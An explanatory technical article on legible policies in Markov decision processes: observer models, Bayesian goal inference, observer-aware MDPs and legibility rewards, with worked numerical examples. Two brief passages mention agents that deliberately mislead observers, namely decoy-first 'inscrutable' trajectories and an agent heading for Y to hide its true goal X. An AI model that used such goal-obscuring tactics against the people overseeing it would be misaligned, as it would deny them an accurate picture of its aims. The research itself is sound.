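# Legible and transparent policies in Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

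## What makes a policy legible

A legible policy is a rule for acting that lets an observer infer an agent's goal early and correctly from its actions alone. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car or a piece of software, and the observer may be a person or another program. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. The car might save time by approaching fast and braking late, but if it slows down earlier, the pedestrian can tell that it intends to stop.

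Robotics researchers gave the idea a mathematical form in 2013, for the movements of a robot's arm. Researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning have since extended it to agents whose actions do not always have the intended effect, which are usually modeled with Markov decision processes. Some planning researchers call the same aim transparent planning.

### Markov decision processes

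For example, a bicycle courier has a parcel for a customer on the far side of a railway line. The route over a bridge always takes six minutes. The other route reaches a level crossing after two minutes. The crossing is open three times in four, and the courier then reaches the customer in another two minutes. The barrier is down one time in four, and the wait and the rest of the ride then take another six minutes.

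In a Markov decision process (MDP) for this problem, the states are the courier's possible locations, with the barrier up or down, and the actions are the courier's options in each state. Transition probabilities, here 3/4 and 1/4, give the chance of each next state, and a reward, here −1 for every minute, measures how well the courier is doing. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, treats this as an assumption about how the modeller defines the states. If the barrier stays down longer at rush hour, the state should include the time of day.

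Most MDPs also have a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes earlier rewards count more. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) instead interprets 1 − γ as the probability, at each step, that the agent enters a state where it earns nothing more. For a ride of a few minutes, γ can be 1.

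A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. "Ride to the crossing, and wait if the barrier is down" is a policy. To find the best one, the courier can compare Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected total reward of taking it now and acting optimally for a given goal afterwards. Waiting at a closed barrier takes six minutes and turning back would take at least seven, so waiting is optimal. The Q-value of heading for the crossing is then −(2 + 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6) = −5. The Q-value of the bridge is −6, so the courier should try the crossing. The same two actions would have different Q-values if the customer were on the near side of the line, which is why behaviour carries information about goals.

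An observer has the reverse problem. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) uses the term degeneracy for the fact that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. More observation does not solve this by itself. A courier who takes the long route by the river every day may love the river and plan well, or may be in a hurry and plan badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes more generally that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward without an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The designer of a legible agent has to make that assumption on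 the observer's behalf.

### Legible motion and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability are different properties that often conflict. Roboticists had previously treated legible motion as a by-product of unsurprising motion. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legibility therefore depends on inferring a goal from actions, as when someone sees a friend pour beans into a grinder and infers that the friend wants coffee. Predictability depends on the reverse inference, as when someone who knows that the friend wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder.

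The formula for legibility starts from a cost C for every path, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low. Path length is a simple case. The observer expects cheap paths and considers costlier ones exponentially less likely, in proportion to exp(−C). Suppose that a robot's hand has left its starting point S and reached a point Q. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, ask what share of all the paths from S to a goal G, weighted by their probability, begins with this snippet of movement. Adding up all possible paths is hard, so they let the cheapest path stand in for the whole sum. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the snippet given the goal into the probability of the goal given the snippet:

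P(G | snippet) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(snippet) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

Here V(Q, G) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from Q to G, V(S, G) is the same from the start, and P(G) is the observer's prior probability of G. The sign ∝ means that the values are divided by their sum over all goals, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of the hand's path so far plus the best path from there to G with the cost of the best path from the start. The less extra cost the movement so far adds to reaching G, the more probable G is.

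In a made-up example, a green and a red object are initially equally likely to be the target, and the minimum cost of reaching each from the start is 3. The hand swings out to one side at a cost of 1.5, which leaves a remaining cost of 2 to green and 3 to red. The total cost is then 3.5 for green and 4.5 for red, which exceeds the minimum by 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. The probability of green is exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.73. It would still be 0.5 if the hand had moved straight up the middle, equally far from both.

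The legibility of a whole path is the average of this probability for the true goal over the duration of the movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | snippet up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time. Predictability is exp(−C) for the whole path. The two scores can favour different paths because only legibility depends on the other goals. A robot that maximises predictability reaches straight for the object, while one that maximises legibility swings away from the wrong object, even though nobody programmed it to exaggerate. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is also the direct path, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits C because very odd movements left viewers less sure of the goal.

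People's judgements largely support the contrast. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 online participants videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some viewers rated how well the path matched what they had expected, and the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video once they knew the goal, and scored higher for guessing correctly sooner. Their scores averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small. For HERB, however, the predictable path did not match expectations any better than the legible one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected of HERB, they got five different paths. One person thought that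 the robot's big hand would knock over the other object. The assumed cost C was therefore wrong for HERB, and no single C could have matched everyone's expectations.

Even so, *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) still uses this definition, scoring a path by how high the probability of the true goal stays from early on. It also reverses the score to produce paths that first head for a decoy.

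### When outcomes are random

These measures score a single path, which is enough if the robot's arm goes where its motors send it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that when the outcome of every action is certain, the best fixed sequence of actions and the best policy are equivalent. A policy has an advantage mainly when outcomes are uncertain.

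Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, use a toy blocks world in which picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails with probability 0.1 and the block lands on the table. A plan with five placements has a 59% chance of running as written. In the other 41% of cases, the agent reaches a state for which the plan, however legible, has no action. The agent therefore needs an action for every state it may reach, and those actions should also indicate its goal. The same need arises when a person causes the unexpected changes. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which studies robots that share control with a human user, scores each action separately by comparing its probability under the intended goal with its probability under the most confusable alternative. It avoids whole-path scores because a planner has to optimise them in advance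 and cannot react immediately to what the user does.

Chance also makes the observer's job harder, because the outcome may differ from what the agent chose. A courier standing at a closed barrier is there partly by bad luck, so the observer learns little from the stop about which customer is waiting. In the 2021 paper by Miura and Zilberstein, an agent in a maze can step in any of eight directions but veers to the left or right of its chosen direction with probability 0.15 each. Suppose that a veer can turn a step south into a step southeast. An observer who sees a step southeast should consider it almost five times as likely (0.7 against 0.15) from an agent that chose southeast as from one that chose south. If the observer can see which action the agent attempted, chance no longer affects the inference. Otherwise, the observer has to consider every action that might have produced the step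 and weight each by its probability.

Miura and Zilberstein note that a legible agent's best action depends on what the observer already believes as well as on the physical state. A detour that would persuade an undecided observer is unnecessary if the observer has already guessed the goal. So a legible agent may need a history-dependent policy, which takes into account everything that has happened so far, whereas an ordinary MDP agent needs only a stationary policy, which depends on the current state alone.

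Methods for this harder setting came slowly. In 2022, Faria, Melo and Paiva still wrote in *Guess what I'm doing* that attempts to extend legibility beyond robot motion either assumed deterministic outcomes or needed too much computation.

### Three roads, two goals

A very small example is enough to show the conflict between cost and clarity. An agent stands at a start from which three roads lead off. Its goal is either A or B, and the observer does not know which. Every road leads to both goals, at these costs:

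| Road | Cost to reach A | Cost to reach B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 7 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 7 | 5 |

An agent that only minimizes cost takes the middle road whether its goal is A or B. The middle road is therefore the most predictable choice for either goal, but also the least informative. An observer who sees the agent set off down it learns nothing about which goal the agent has, and even a cleverer observer couldn't tell until the agent turned off towards one of them.

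The left road, by contrast, costs an agent bound for A one unit more than necessary, and an agent bound for B three units more. An observer who believes that agents mostly avoid waste will take a left turn as evidence that the agent is bound for A, but not as proof, because an agent bound for B might turn left by mistake. A right turn suggests B in the same way. An agent bound for A can thus make its goal fairly clear at the first step, for one extra unit of cost.

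### What the builder has to decide

The builder of a legible agent starts with the observer model, an assumption about how the observer forms beliefs from the agent's behaviour, because every other calculation depends on it. In the three-road example, the observer model determines how strongly a left turn suggests A. An observer who thinks that agents choose roads at random would learn nothing from the agent's choice.

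The builder also has to choose an objective. It might reward the agent for what the observer believes at each step, as in an observer-aware MDP, or score each action by how well it separates the goals, without considering belief. The objective determines how much the agent loses by making its goal clear. An agent heading for A loses one unit, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the observer will do with the knowledge. Knowing the agent's goal is more useful to a pedestrian about to step off the kerb than to someone watching from a window.

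It makes sense to pick a solution method only after these steps. Anyone can compare three roads by eye, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a reward that depends on belief may depend on all of them. The last step is to test the policy with real observers. HERB's designers had a sound formula and a reasonable cost function, but people still expected the robot to move differently.

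## Modelling how the observer infers a goal

To plan a legible policy, the builder has to calculate what the observer will believe after each possible action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that people infer goals by inverting a model of planning. The observer considers how an agent would act with each possible goal, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. Miura and Zilberstein used this idea in observer-aware MDPs and named the formula the BST update, after the three surnames. Later work such as *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) still uses it.

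Every probability in the update is the agent's guess about what the observer assumes. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), the agent therefore has two models of itself, its own and the one it attributes to the observer. The two models have the same structure, but their probabilities can differ. For example, a robot may know that one of its wheels slips, while the person watching does not.

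### From planning to belief

Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) describe how to model the observer in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*. The designer lists the goals the observer might consider, writes a reward function for each, and solves the MDP once per goal, ignoring the observer. This gives Q(s, a, g), the Q-value of action a in state s for goal g.

People do not expect perfect choices, so the next step turns the Q-values into a Boltzmann policy, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability:

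π(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

The sum covers every action a′ available in s. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the policy comes closer to always choosing the best one. Some papers use a temperature τ = 1/β instead.

Bayes' rule then gives the belief. Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The new belief in g is proportional to the old belief times the probability that an agent with goal g would produce what the observer has just seen. That probability is the chance that such an agent chooses a, times the chance that a leads from s to s′. Earlier states drop out, because both chances depend only on the current state. The update is therefore

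b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(a | s, g) × T(s′ | s, a, g)

where b is the old belief, b′ is the new one and T is the assumed transition probability. The update works with any assumed policy, and researchers in deterministic planning often derive theirs from the costs of whole plans.

The transition probability is usually the same for every goal, so it cancels. It matters when the effect of an action depends on the goal. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, for example, standing still at A ends the task for an agent whose goal is A, but not for an agent whose goal is B.

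Each update multiplies the observer's belief by the likelihood of the latest action, so weak evidence accumulates over several steps. At the start of that maze, with β = 1, the Boltzmann probability of heading south is about 0.08 for goal A and 0.05 for goal B. An undecided observer who sees the agent choose south should raise the belief in A from 0.5 to about 0.62. Three choices in a row with the same probability ratio would raise it from 0.5 to 0.80.

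### Beliefs on the three roads

In the three-road example, the Q-values for an agent heading for A are −4 for the middle road, −5 for the left and −7 for the right. With β = 1, the exponentials are 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0009, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. For an agent heading for B, the left and right values swap.

If the observer initially considers both goals equally likely, a left turn raises its belief in A to 0.260 / (0.260 + 0.035), or 0.88. Taking the middle road leaves it at 0.5. The formula Dragan and Srinivasa used for a robot's hand also gives 0.88 for the left turn. It compares each action with the best one instead of with the sum over all actions, but this makes no difference in this symmetrical example.

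A smaller or larger β changes both the road that the observer expects and the force of a left turn:

| β | Middle, if bound for A | Left, if bound for A | Right, if bound for A | Belief in A after a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.346 | 0.210 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 | 0.998 |

The last column is 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), because the left road costs two units more for B than for A. With β = 3, a left turn is almost proof that the agent is bound for A, since an agent bound for B would turn left only about once in 8,500 times. But the turn is also surprising, because even an agent bound for A would turn left less than one time in twenty.

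### Seeing movements but not choices

For an observer who sees only where the agent goes, Miura and Zilberstein sum over the actions that the agent might have attempted:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × Σ π(a | s, g) × T(s′ | s, a, g)

Suppose that the junction of the three roads is icy. An agent choosing the left or right road slides onto the middle one with probability 0.2, and an agent choosing the middle road slides onto each of the others with probability 0.1. The ice also changes the Q-values. For goal A, the expected cost of choosing left is now 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the middle and 6.4 for the right. With β = 1, an agent heading for A chooses left with probability 0.371, the middle with 0.554 and right with 0.075.

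An observer who could see the agent choose left would give A a probability of 0.83. An observer who sees only that the agent is on the left road has to allow for the chance that it chose the middle and slid. An agent bound for A ends up on the left road with probability 0.8 × 0.371 + 0.1 × 0.554 = 0.352, and an agent bound for B with probability 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.554 = 0.115, so this observer gives A a probability of only 0.75. The model must be extended further if the observer also cannot always see the agent's position.

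### How well the update fits people

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the update against people's judgements. Participants watched a dot move through a maze with up to three marked goals, and the experimenters told them it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people rated the likelihood of each goal whenever the animation paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete routes and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

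The versions of the model differed in what they assumed about goals. The simplest gave the agent one fixed goal, another let the goal change after any action, and a third allowed a subgoal on the way. Baker and colleagues also tried a rule of thumb that used only the latest movement. These are the correlations with people's average ratings:

| Assumption | Goal during the movement | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
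|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest movement counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Researchers on legibility often cite these results in support of the BST update, but they usually combine it with one fixed goal, the assumption that fit worst in all three experiments. The 0.82 is the most relevant figure, because a legible agent's observer forms beliefs while the agent is moving. The fixed-goal version was bound to fit poorly in the hindsight task, because it gives the same answer for every point on a path.

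Most of the largest errors in the first experiment came from trials with a gap in a wall. In one, the dot went around the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to B. People then considered A nearly twice as likely as B. The fixed-goal model also favoured A, but the rule of thumb did not, because the latest movement suited both goals equally. When the dot turned towards B, people switched to B immediately, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier detour. On most other trials, all four models made similar predictions.

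If an observer expects the agent's goal to change, early signals affect the observer's belief less over time. Suppose that after a left turn an observer assigns probability 0.88 to goal A, and thinks that at each step the agent has a one-in-four chance of picking a new goal at random, with all goals equally likely. An uninformative step then lowers the probability to 0.79, and a second lowers it to 0.71. A legible agent may therefore have to repeat its signal, which would be wasteful under the fixed-goal model.

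The mazes also did not test how people allow for chance when inferring a goal, because every movement in the models had its intended effect. The correlations are with averages, so individual observers may have differed a good deal from the model.

### Choosing the goals, the prior and β

In these experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen, but someone building a system has to guess them. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, pointed out that a Bayesian analysis implicitly assumes that the hypotheses do not overlap and together cover every possibility. If the true goal is missing from the observer's set, its probability stays at zero whatever the agent does, and the observer divides all its belief among the other goals.

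The agent can also mislead an observer who considers a goal that the builder forgot. Suppose the left road also leads to a café, and reaching the café costs 3 by the left road, 6 by the middle and 9 by the right. The agent turns left to show that it is heading for A, and the builder's model gives the observer a belief of 0.88 in A. But an observer who initially considers A, B and the café equally likely would assign probability 0.21 to A and 0.76 to the café.

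Goals can also overlap. Kautz gives the example of someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. That person may be planning a robbery, or may be going hunting and need to cash a cheque first. An observer that considers only single goals cannot consider the second explanation, which combines two.

The prior matters most when the agent has only a few steps in which to signal. With β = 1 and a prior of 0.1 for A, a left turn raises the observer's belief in A to only 0.45, so the observer would still guess B. An agent whose builder assumed equal priors would stop signalling too soon. If the builder underestimates the prior for A, the agent will take a detour that the observer doesn't need.

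A wrong β has similar effects. If β is too high, the builder expects a small detour to convince people when it does not, and if β is too low, the agent exaggerates. There is no standard value, partly because β depends on the units of reward. With β = 1, rewriting the three-road costs in half-units, which doubles every number, would raise the belief after a left turn from 0.88 to 0.98. Miura and Zilberstein used β = 1 for their mazes and blocks but 0.25 for a self-driving car, where the differences in value were much larger.

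The best β also depends on the model's other assumptions. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the fixed-goal version fitted best with β = 0.5, because it could explain detours only as mistakes, while the version with changing goals fitted best with β = 2. In the third experiment, where the paths were less erratic, the subgoal version fitted best with β = 5.

Fitting β to how people act is unreliable, because *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that a model which predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. In the paper's example with nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the correct set of goals a probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the other. Asking people what they believe at several points along a path, as Baker and colleagues did, and fitting β to the answers would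 be better.

Finally, the builder can add a "random agent" to the list, which picks every action with equal probability. Without it, the observer has to explain any behaviour by one of the goals. With a prior of 0.1 for the random agent and 0.45 for each goal, a left turn at β = 1 raises the belief in a random agent to 0.20, while the belief in A reaches only 0.70. The middle road lowers the belief in a random agent to 0.05. This gives an agent meant to seem purposeful a reason to keep its detours small. But if the random agent starts with a prior of one third, equal to A and B, it becomes the most probable explanation of a left turn, at 0.53, and the model would discourage a useful signal.

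### Observers who recognise a signal

The BST update also assumes, through its Boltzmann policy, that the agent cares only about its task and ignores the observer. Kautz contrasts this case, called keyhole recognition, with intended recognition, in which the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately making its intentions clear. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered list the assumptions that designers of goal-recognition systems have to choose, including whether the agent knows that someone is watching and whether it is cooperative or adversarial.

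A legible agent breaks the keyhole assumption as soon as it makes a detour for the observer's benefit. An observer who knows this should infer more from the detour. Suppose the observer thinks the agent would accept four extra units of cost to raise the belief in its true goal from 0 to 1. A left turn raises the belief in A by 0.38, which is worth 1.52 units to an agent bound for A, more than the one unit of extra cost. If the observer also assumes β = 1, the probability it gives to an agent bound for A turning left rises from 0.26 to 0.63. For an agent bound for B, it falls from 0.035 to 0.004. The belief in A after a left turn is then 0.99 instead of 0.88.

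The absence of a signal also becomes informative. In an example from Milli and Dragan, an observer wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while someone who wants to show that it is allowed always uses the grass. With equal priors, an observer who sees a person on the pavement and makes the keyhole assumption believes with probability 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. An observer who expects a demonstration is certain that it is forbidden. If the grass is allowed and the person is just walking, this second observer will be wrong half the time.

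The agent could plan for the more sophisticated observer, but an observer might foresee that too, and so on without end. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) describe this as a hierarchy. It starts with an actor who ignores the observer, followed by a literal observer who assumes such an actor, an actor who plans for the literal observer, and a pragmatic observer who expects that planning. They note that such models usually need only a few levels to predict behaviour well. Miura and Zilberstein treat the general problem as an interactive POMDP, in which agents hold beliefs about each other's models. This is much harder to solve than an observer-aware MDP, which avoids the recursion by fixing one observer model in advance.

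Milli and Dragan's main theorem helps to show when that is safe. They consider cooperative games, in which the actor and the observer receive the same payoff, and prove the following order:

signalling actor, pragmatic observer ≥ signalling actor, literal observer ≥ ordinary actor, literal observer ≥ ordinary actor, pragmatic observer

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic observer by definition responds optimally to a signalling actor, so a literal observer cannot do better with that actor. A signalling actor does at least as well with a literal observer as an ordinary actor does. A literal observer responds optimally to an ordinary actor. Milli and Dragan had a human actor and a robot observer in mind, but the proof also works with those roles reversed. So an agent that plans its signals for a literal observer loses nothing if the observer turns out to be pragmatic, provided that both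 want the same thing and the observer responds optimally.

Real people may not respond optimally, but an experiment by Ho and colleagues suggests that the literal model is a reasonable start. Participants moved a circle across coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half only tried to score well, while the other half also had to show a partner which colours were safe. Other people then watched the recordings and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high for recordings made to show the colours. Telling observers that a recording was meant to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14 and did not help significantly more with the actual demonstrations, so the signals worked mostly without observers knowing about them.

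Milli and Dragan analysed 60 people's behaviour in an experiment of the same design. A computer observer that expected signalling inferred the colours no better than a literal one, even from people who were trying to teach. One reason was that the signalling model was the better fit for only 70% of those people. In simulations, however, this caused a loss of only about ten percentage points, too little to explain the whole result.

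An observer is more likely to notice a signal if the movement looks odd. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people interpret movements as communicative if they are unlikely to serve any external goal, especially if they are repetitive. A slightly wide turn towards A would probably pass as ordinary driving, but circling at the junction would not. Once people recognise a signal, its apparent purpose also matters. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports experiments in which people learned the meaning of new words partly from a speaker's gestures, but only if the gestures were part of an intentional act of communication.

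The literal model is least reliable when the agent and the observer want different things. Miura and Zilberstein describe an agent that heads for Y to hide that its real goal is X. A literal observer would grow more confident with every step that the goal is Y, while an observer who suspected deception might infer X from the same movements.

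## Stating the problem as an observer-aware Markov decision process

An observer model predicts what the observer will believe after each action, but planning also requires specifying which beliefs are desirable. The observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021, combines the two in an MDP whose reward may depend on the observer's assumed belief. It generalizes their 2020 legible MDP (L-MDP), which rewards an agent only for moving the observer's belief towards the agent's true goal.

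### The parts of the definition

An OAMDP has eight parts, shown here for an agent bound for A in the three-road example:

| Part | Meaning | On the three roads |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | The junction, the roads and the two goals |
| A | Actions | Left, middle or right |
| T | Transition probabilities | Each action leads to the chosen road with probability 1 |
| γ | Discount factor | 1 |
| ι | Initial state | The junction |
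| Θ | Types | Bound for A, bound for B |
| B | The observer's assumed belief after each history | The BST update with β = 1 |
| R | Reward for a state, an action and a belief | For example, the probability of A |

The first five parts are an ordinary MDP without its reward. A history h is the sequence of states and actions so far, and B turns it into a belief: 0.5 for each goal at the junction, then 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B after a left turn. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total

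V = E[Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_t, B(h_t))]

The road costs are not part of this total. They affect only B, because the observer uses them to judge how likely each turn is for each goal. A builder who wants the agent to keep the costs low as well has to include them in R.

In principle, B can be any function of the history, including the formula that Dragan and Srinivasa used for robot arms. But the number of histories grows exponentially, so Miura and Zilberstein mostly study Bayesian observers. The builder then only needs to specify the probability that the observer assigns to each action and next state, given the current state and the type. The observer's current belief summarizes everything relevant in the history, so the state and the belief together can serve as the state of a larger MDP, as in the L-MDP. The larger MDP has infinitely many states, so *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware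 MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) divides the beliefs into a grid.

### Whose belief it is

In an OAMDP, the belief is the observer's. The agent knows the state and its own goal, and it calculates the observer's belief only because the agent's reward depends on that belief. In the better-known partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly, so it maintains a belief of its own. A doctor, for example, cannot see a disease, but orders tests and revises a belief about it.

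The agent can therefore know in advance how its action will change the observer's belief. If it turns left, for example, it knows that the observer's belief in A will rise to 0.88. By contrast, if a doctor's accurate model gives a disease a probability of 0.5, a test will probably change that number, but the doctor cannot expect it to rise rather than fall, because the possible new probabilities, weighted by their likelihood, average 0.5.

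Miura and Zilberstein also explain why the obvious translation into a POMDP fails. It treats the agent's location and type as the hidden state, and what the observer sees as a noisy reading of that state. For the observer to form the right beliefs, an agent bound for A that has just turned left would have to be seen on the left road with probability 0.26, the value from the Boltzmann policy. The other 0.74 would have to go to observations of the middle and right roads. But an observer with a clear view never sees the agent on a road it did not take, so the probabilities do not add up to 1.

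OAMDPs also differ from POMDPs in their rewards. In a standard POMDP, the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the possible states. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) also allowed rewards for certainty itself, which suits tasks such as surveillance. They proved that if the reward is a convex function of the belief, then so is the value function, and existing POMDP solvers need only small changes. A reward for certainty is high whichever state the agent is nearly sure of, but a legibility reward has to be high only when the observer is nearly sure of the truth, since an observer who is sure of the wrong goal is worse off than one who is undecided. The value function of an OAMDP need not be convex, and *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* notes that it can even jump between neighbouring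 beliefs.

### Five assumptions about the two agents

Agents that reason about each other need the more general interactive POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) gave its agents beliefs about the world and about other agents' abilities, senses, preferences and beliefs. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons why such problems take so much computation to solve: beliefs about beliefs can have infinitely many dimensions, the number of policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and every level of nesting makes both problems worse.

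Miura and Zilberstein prove that an interactive POMDP is equivalent to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

1. The observer is passive. This rules out a pedestrian who steps back because a car speeds up.
2. The agent knows how the observer perceives and reasons. It cannot be unsure whether β is 1 or 3, or find out as it goes along.
3. The observer sees every state and every action. This rules out an observer whose view is blocked.
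4. The agent sees every state. This rules out a robot with an unreliable position sensor.
5. The reward depends only on the state, the action and the assumed belief. The agent cannot earn anything for what the observer does with the information.

The proof is by induction on time steps. At the start, the agent knows the observer's model. If it knows everything the observer has seen up to some step, it will still know this one step later, because both see the same new state and action and the observer does not act. The agent is therefore always certain of the observer's state of mind and does not need to track probabilities over it.

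The assumptions are sufficient but not all necessary. In Miura and Zilberstein's own maze, the observer cannot see the agent's choices, which breaks assumption 3, but the agent can still calculate the observer's belief from the movements they both see. Assuming a passive observer is a more serious restriction. Miura and Zilberstein point out that in a full multi-agent model, the agent may choose not to be legible when legibility would help nobody. An OAMDP rewards the agent for being understood whether or not anyone needs to understand it.

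The agent can still communicate explicitly with a passive observer. For example, a driver's hand gesture can be one of the actions in an OAMDP, with a large effect on the observer's belief and perhaps a higher cost. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) develops this idea into a model with separate communication actions.

### Choosing a reward for legibility

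Miura and Zilberstein's reward for legibility is the negative Euclidean distance between the current belief b and the ideal belief b\*, which gives the true goal g\* a probability of 1:

R = −√(Σ (b(g) − b\*(g))²)

The builder could also reward the probability of the true goal, b(g\*), or its logarithm, ln b(g\*). They compare as follows when there are two goals:

| Belief in the true goal | Negative distance | Probability | Logarithm |
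|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.40 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.12 | −1.24 | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.88 | −0.17 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

With two goals, the negative distance is −√2 × (1 − b(g\*)), so it rises linearly with the probability. The sign of the reward still matters if rewards stop when the task ends. If the reward is the probability, the agent earns 0.88 for every step on the left road, which gives it a reason to delay finishing. With the negative distance, it loses 0.17 per step and has a reason to finish sooner.

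With three or more goals, the distance also depends on how the observer divides the remaining belief among the other goals. If the true goal has probability 0.5, the reward is −0.61 when two other goals have 0.25 each, but −0.71 when one other goal has the remaining 0.5. This seems sensible, because the observer would guess correctly in the first case but would have to pick between two equally likely goals in the second. The other two rewards are the same in both cases.

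The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, which matters when outcomes are random. Suppose one action leaves the belief in the true goal at 0.5, while another raises it to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.1 with equal probability. The two actions have the same average score under either the probability or the distance. With the logarithm, the first scores −0.69 and the second averages −1.20, so the logarithm suits an agent that must not mislead anyone badly.

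Miura and Zilberstein also suggest the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The order of the two distributions is crucial. The divergence from b to b\* is

KL(b ‖ b\*) = Σ b(g) × ln(b(g) / b\*(g))

Any wrong goal that still has some probability makes this infinite, because b\*(g) is zero. A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, so doubt usually remains until the agent does something that is impossible for every other goal. In the opposite order, only the true goal contributes to the sum, and the result is finite:

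KL(b\* ‖ b) = −ln b(g\*)

Its negative is the logarithmic reward in the table. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, print the infinite version and reward an agent for how much each action reduces it. Taken literally, that reward is infinity minus infinity. A programmer could replace the zeros in b\* with a tiny number, but reversing the order is simpler, because the size of the reward would otherwise depend on the number chosen. At a belief of 0.5, the divergence is 2.8 with a replacement of 0.001 and 6.2 with one of 0.000001.

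If the discount factor γ is 1, rewarding changes in the belief gives the agent no reason to signal early, because the changes add up to the last belief minus the first. Rewarding the level of the belief does encourage early signals, because the agent is rewarded again at every step after the signal. A designer who rewards changes therefore needs γ below 1 to encourage early signals.

Another option is to measure the cost the agent incurs before the belief in its true goal reaches a threshold. Miura and Zilberstein attribute this measure to MacNally and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 for transparent planning. As an OAMDP reward, it would penalize each action until the belief reaches the threshold, and none afterwards. This suits an observer who makes a single decision, such as whether to step off the kerb, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. With β = 1, a left turn would meet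 a threshold of 0.85 but get no credit under one of 0.9.

Miura and Zilberstein used the Euclidean distance in their experiments without comparing it with the alternatives, so the case for it depends on arguments like these.

### Spelling a word with blocks

In one example, an agent stacks four lettered blocks to spell ARMS, while the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. Every action has a cost of 1. The lowest-cost policies for ARMS and RAMS both start by unstacking S. The most legible policy instead starts by putting R on top of A, which makes the remaining cost of spelling RAMS higher than that of spelling ARMS.

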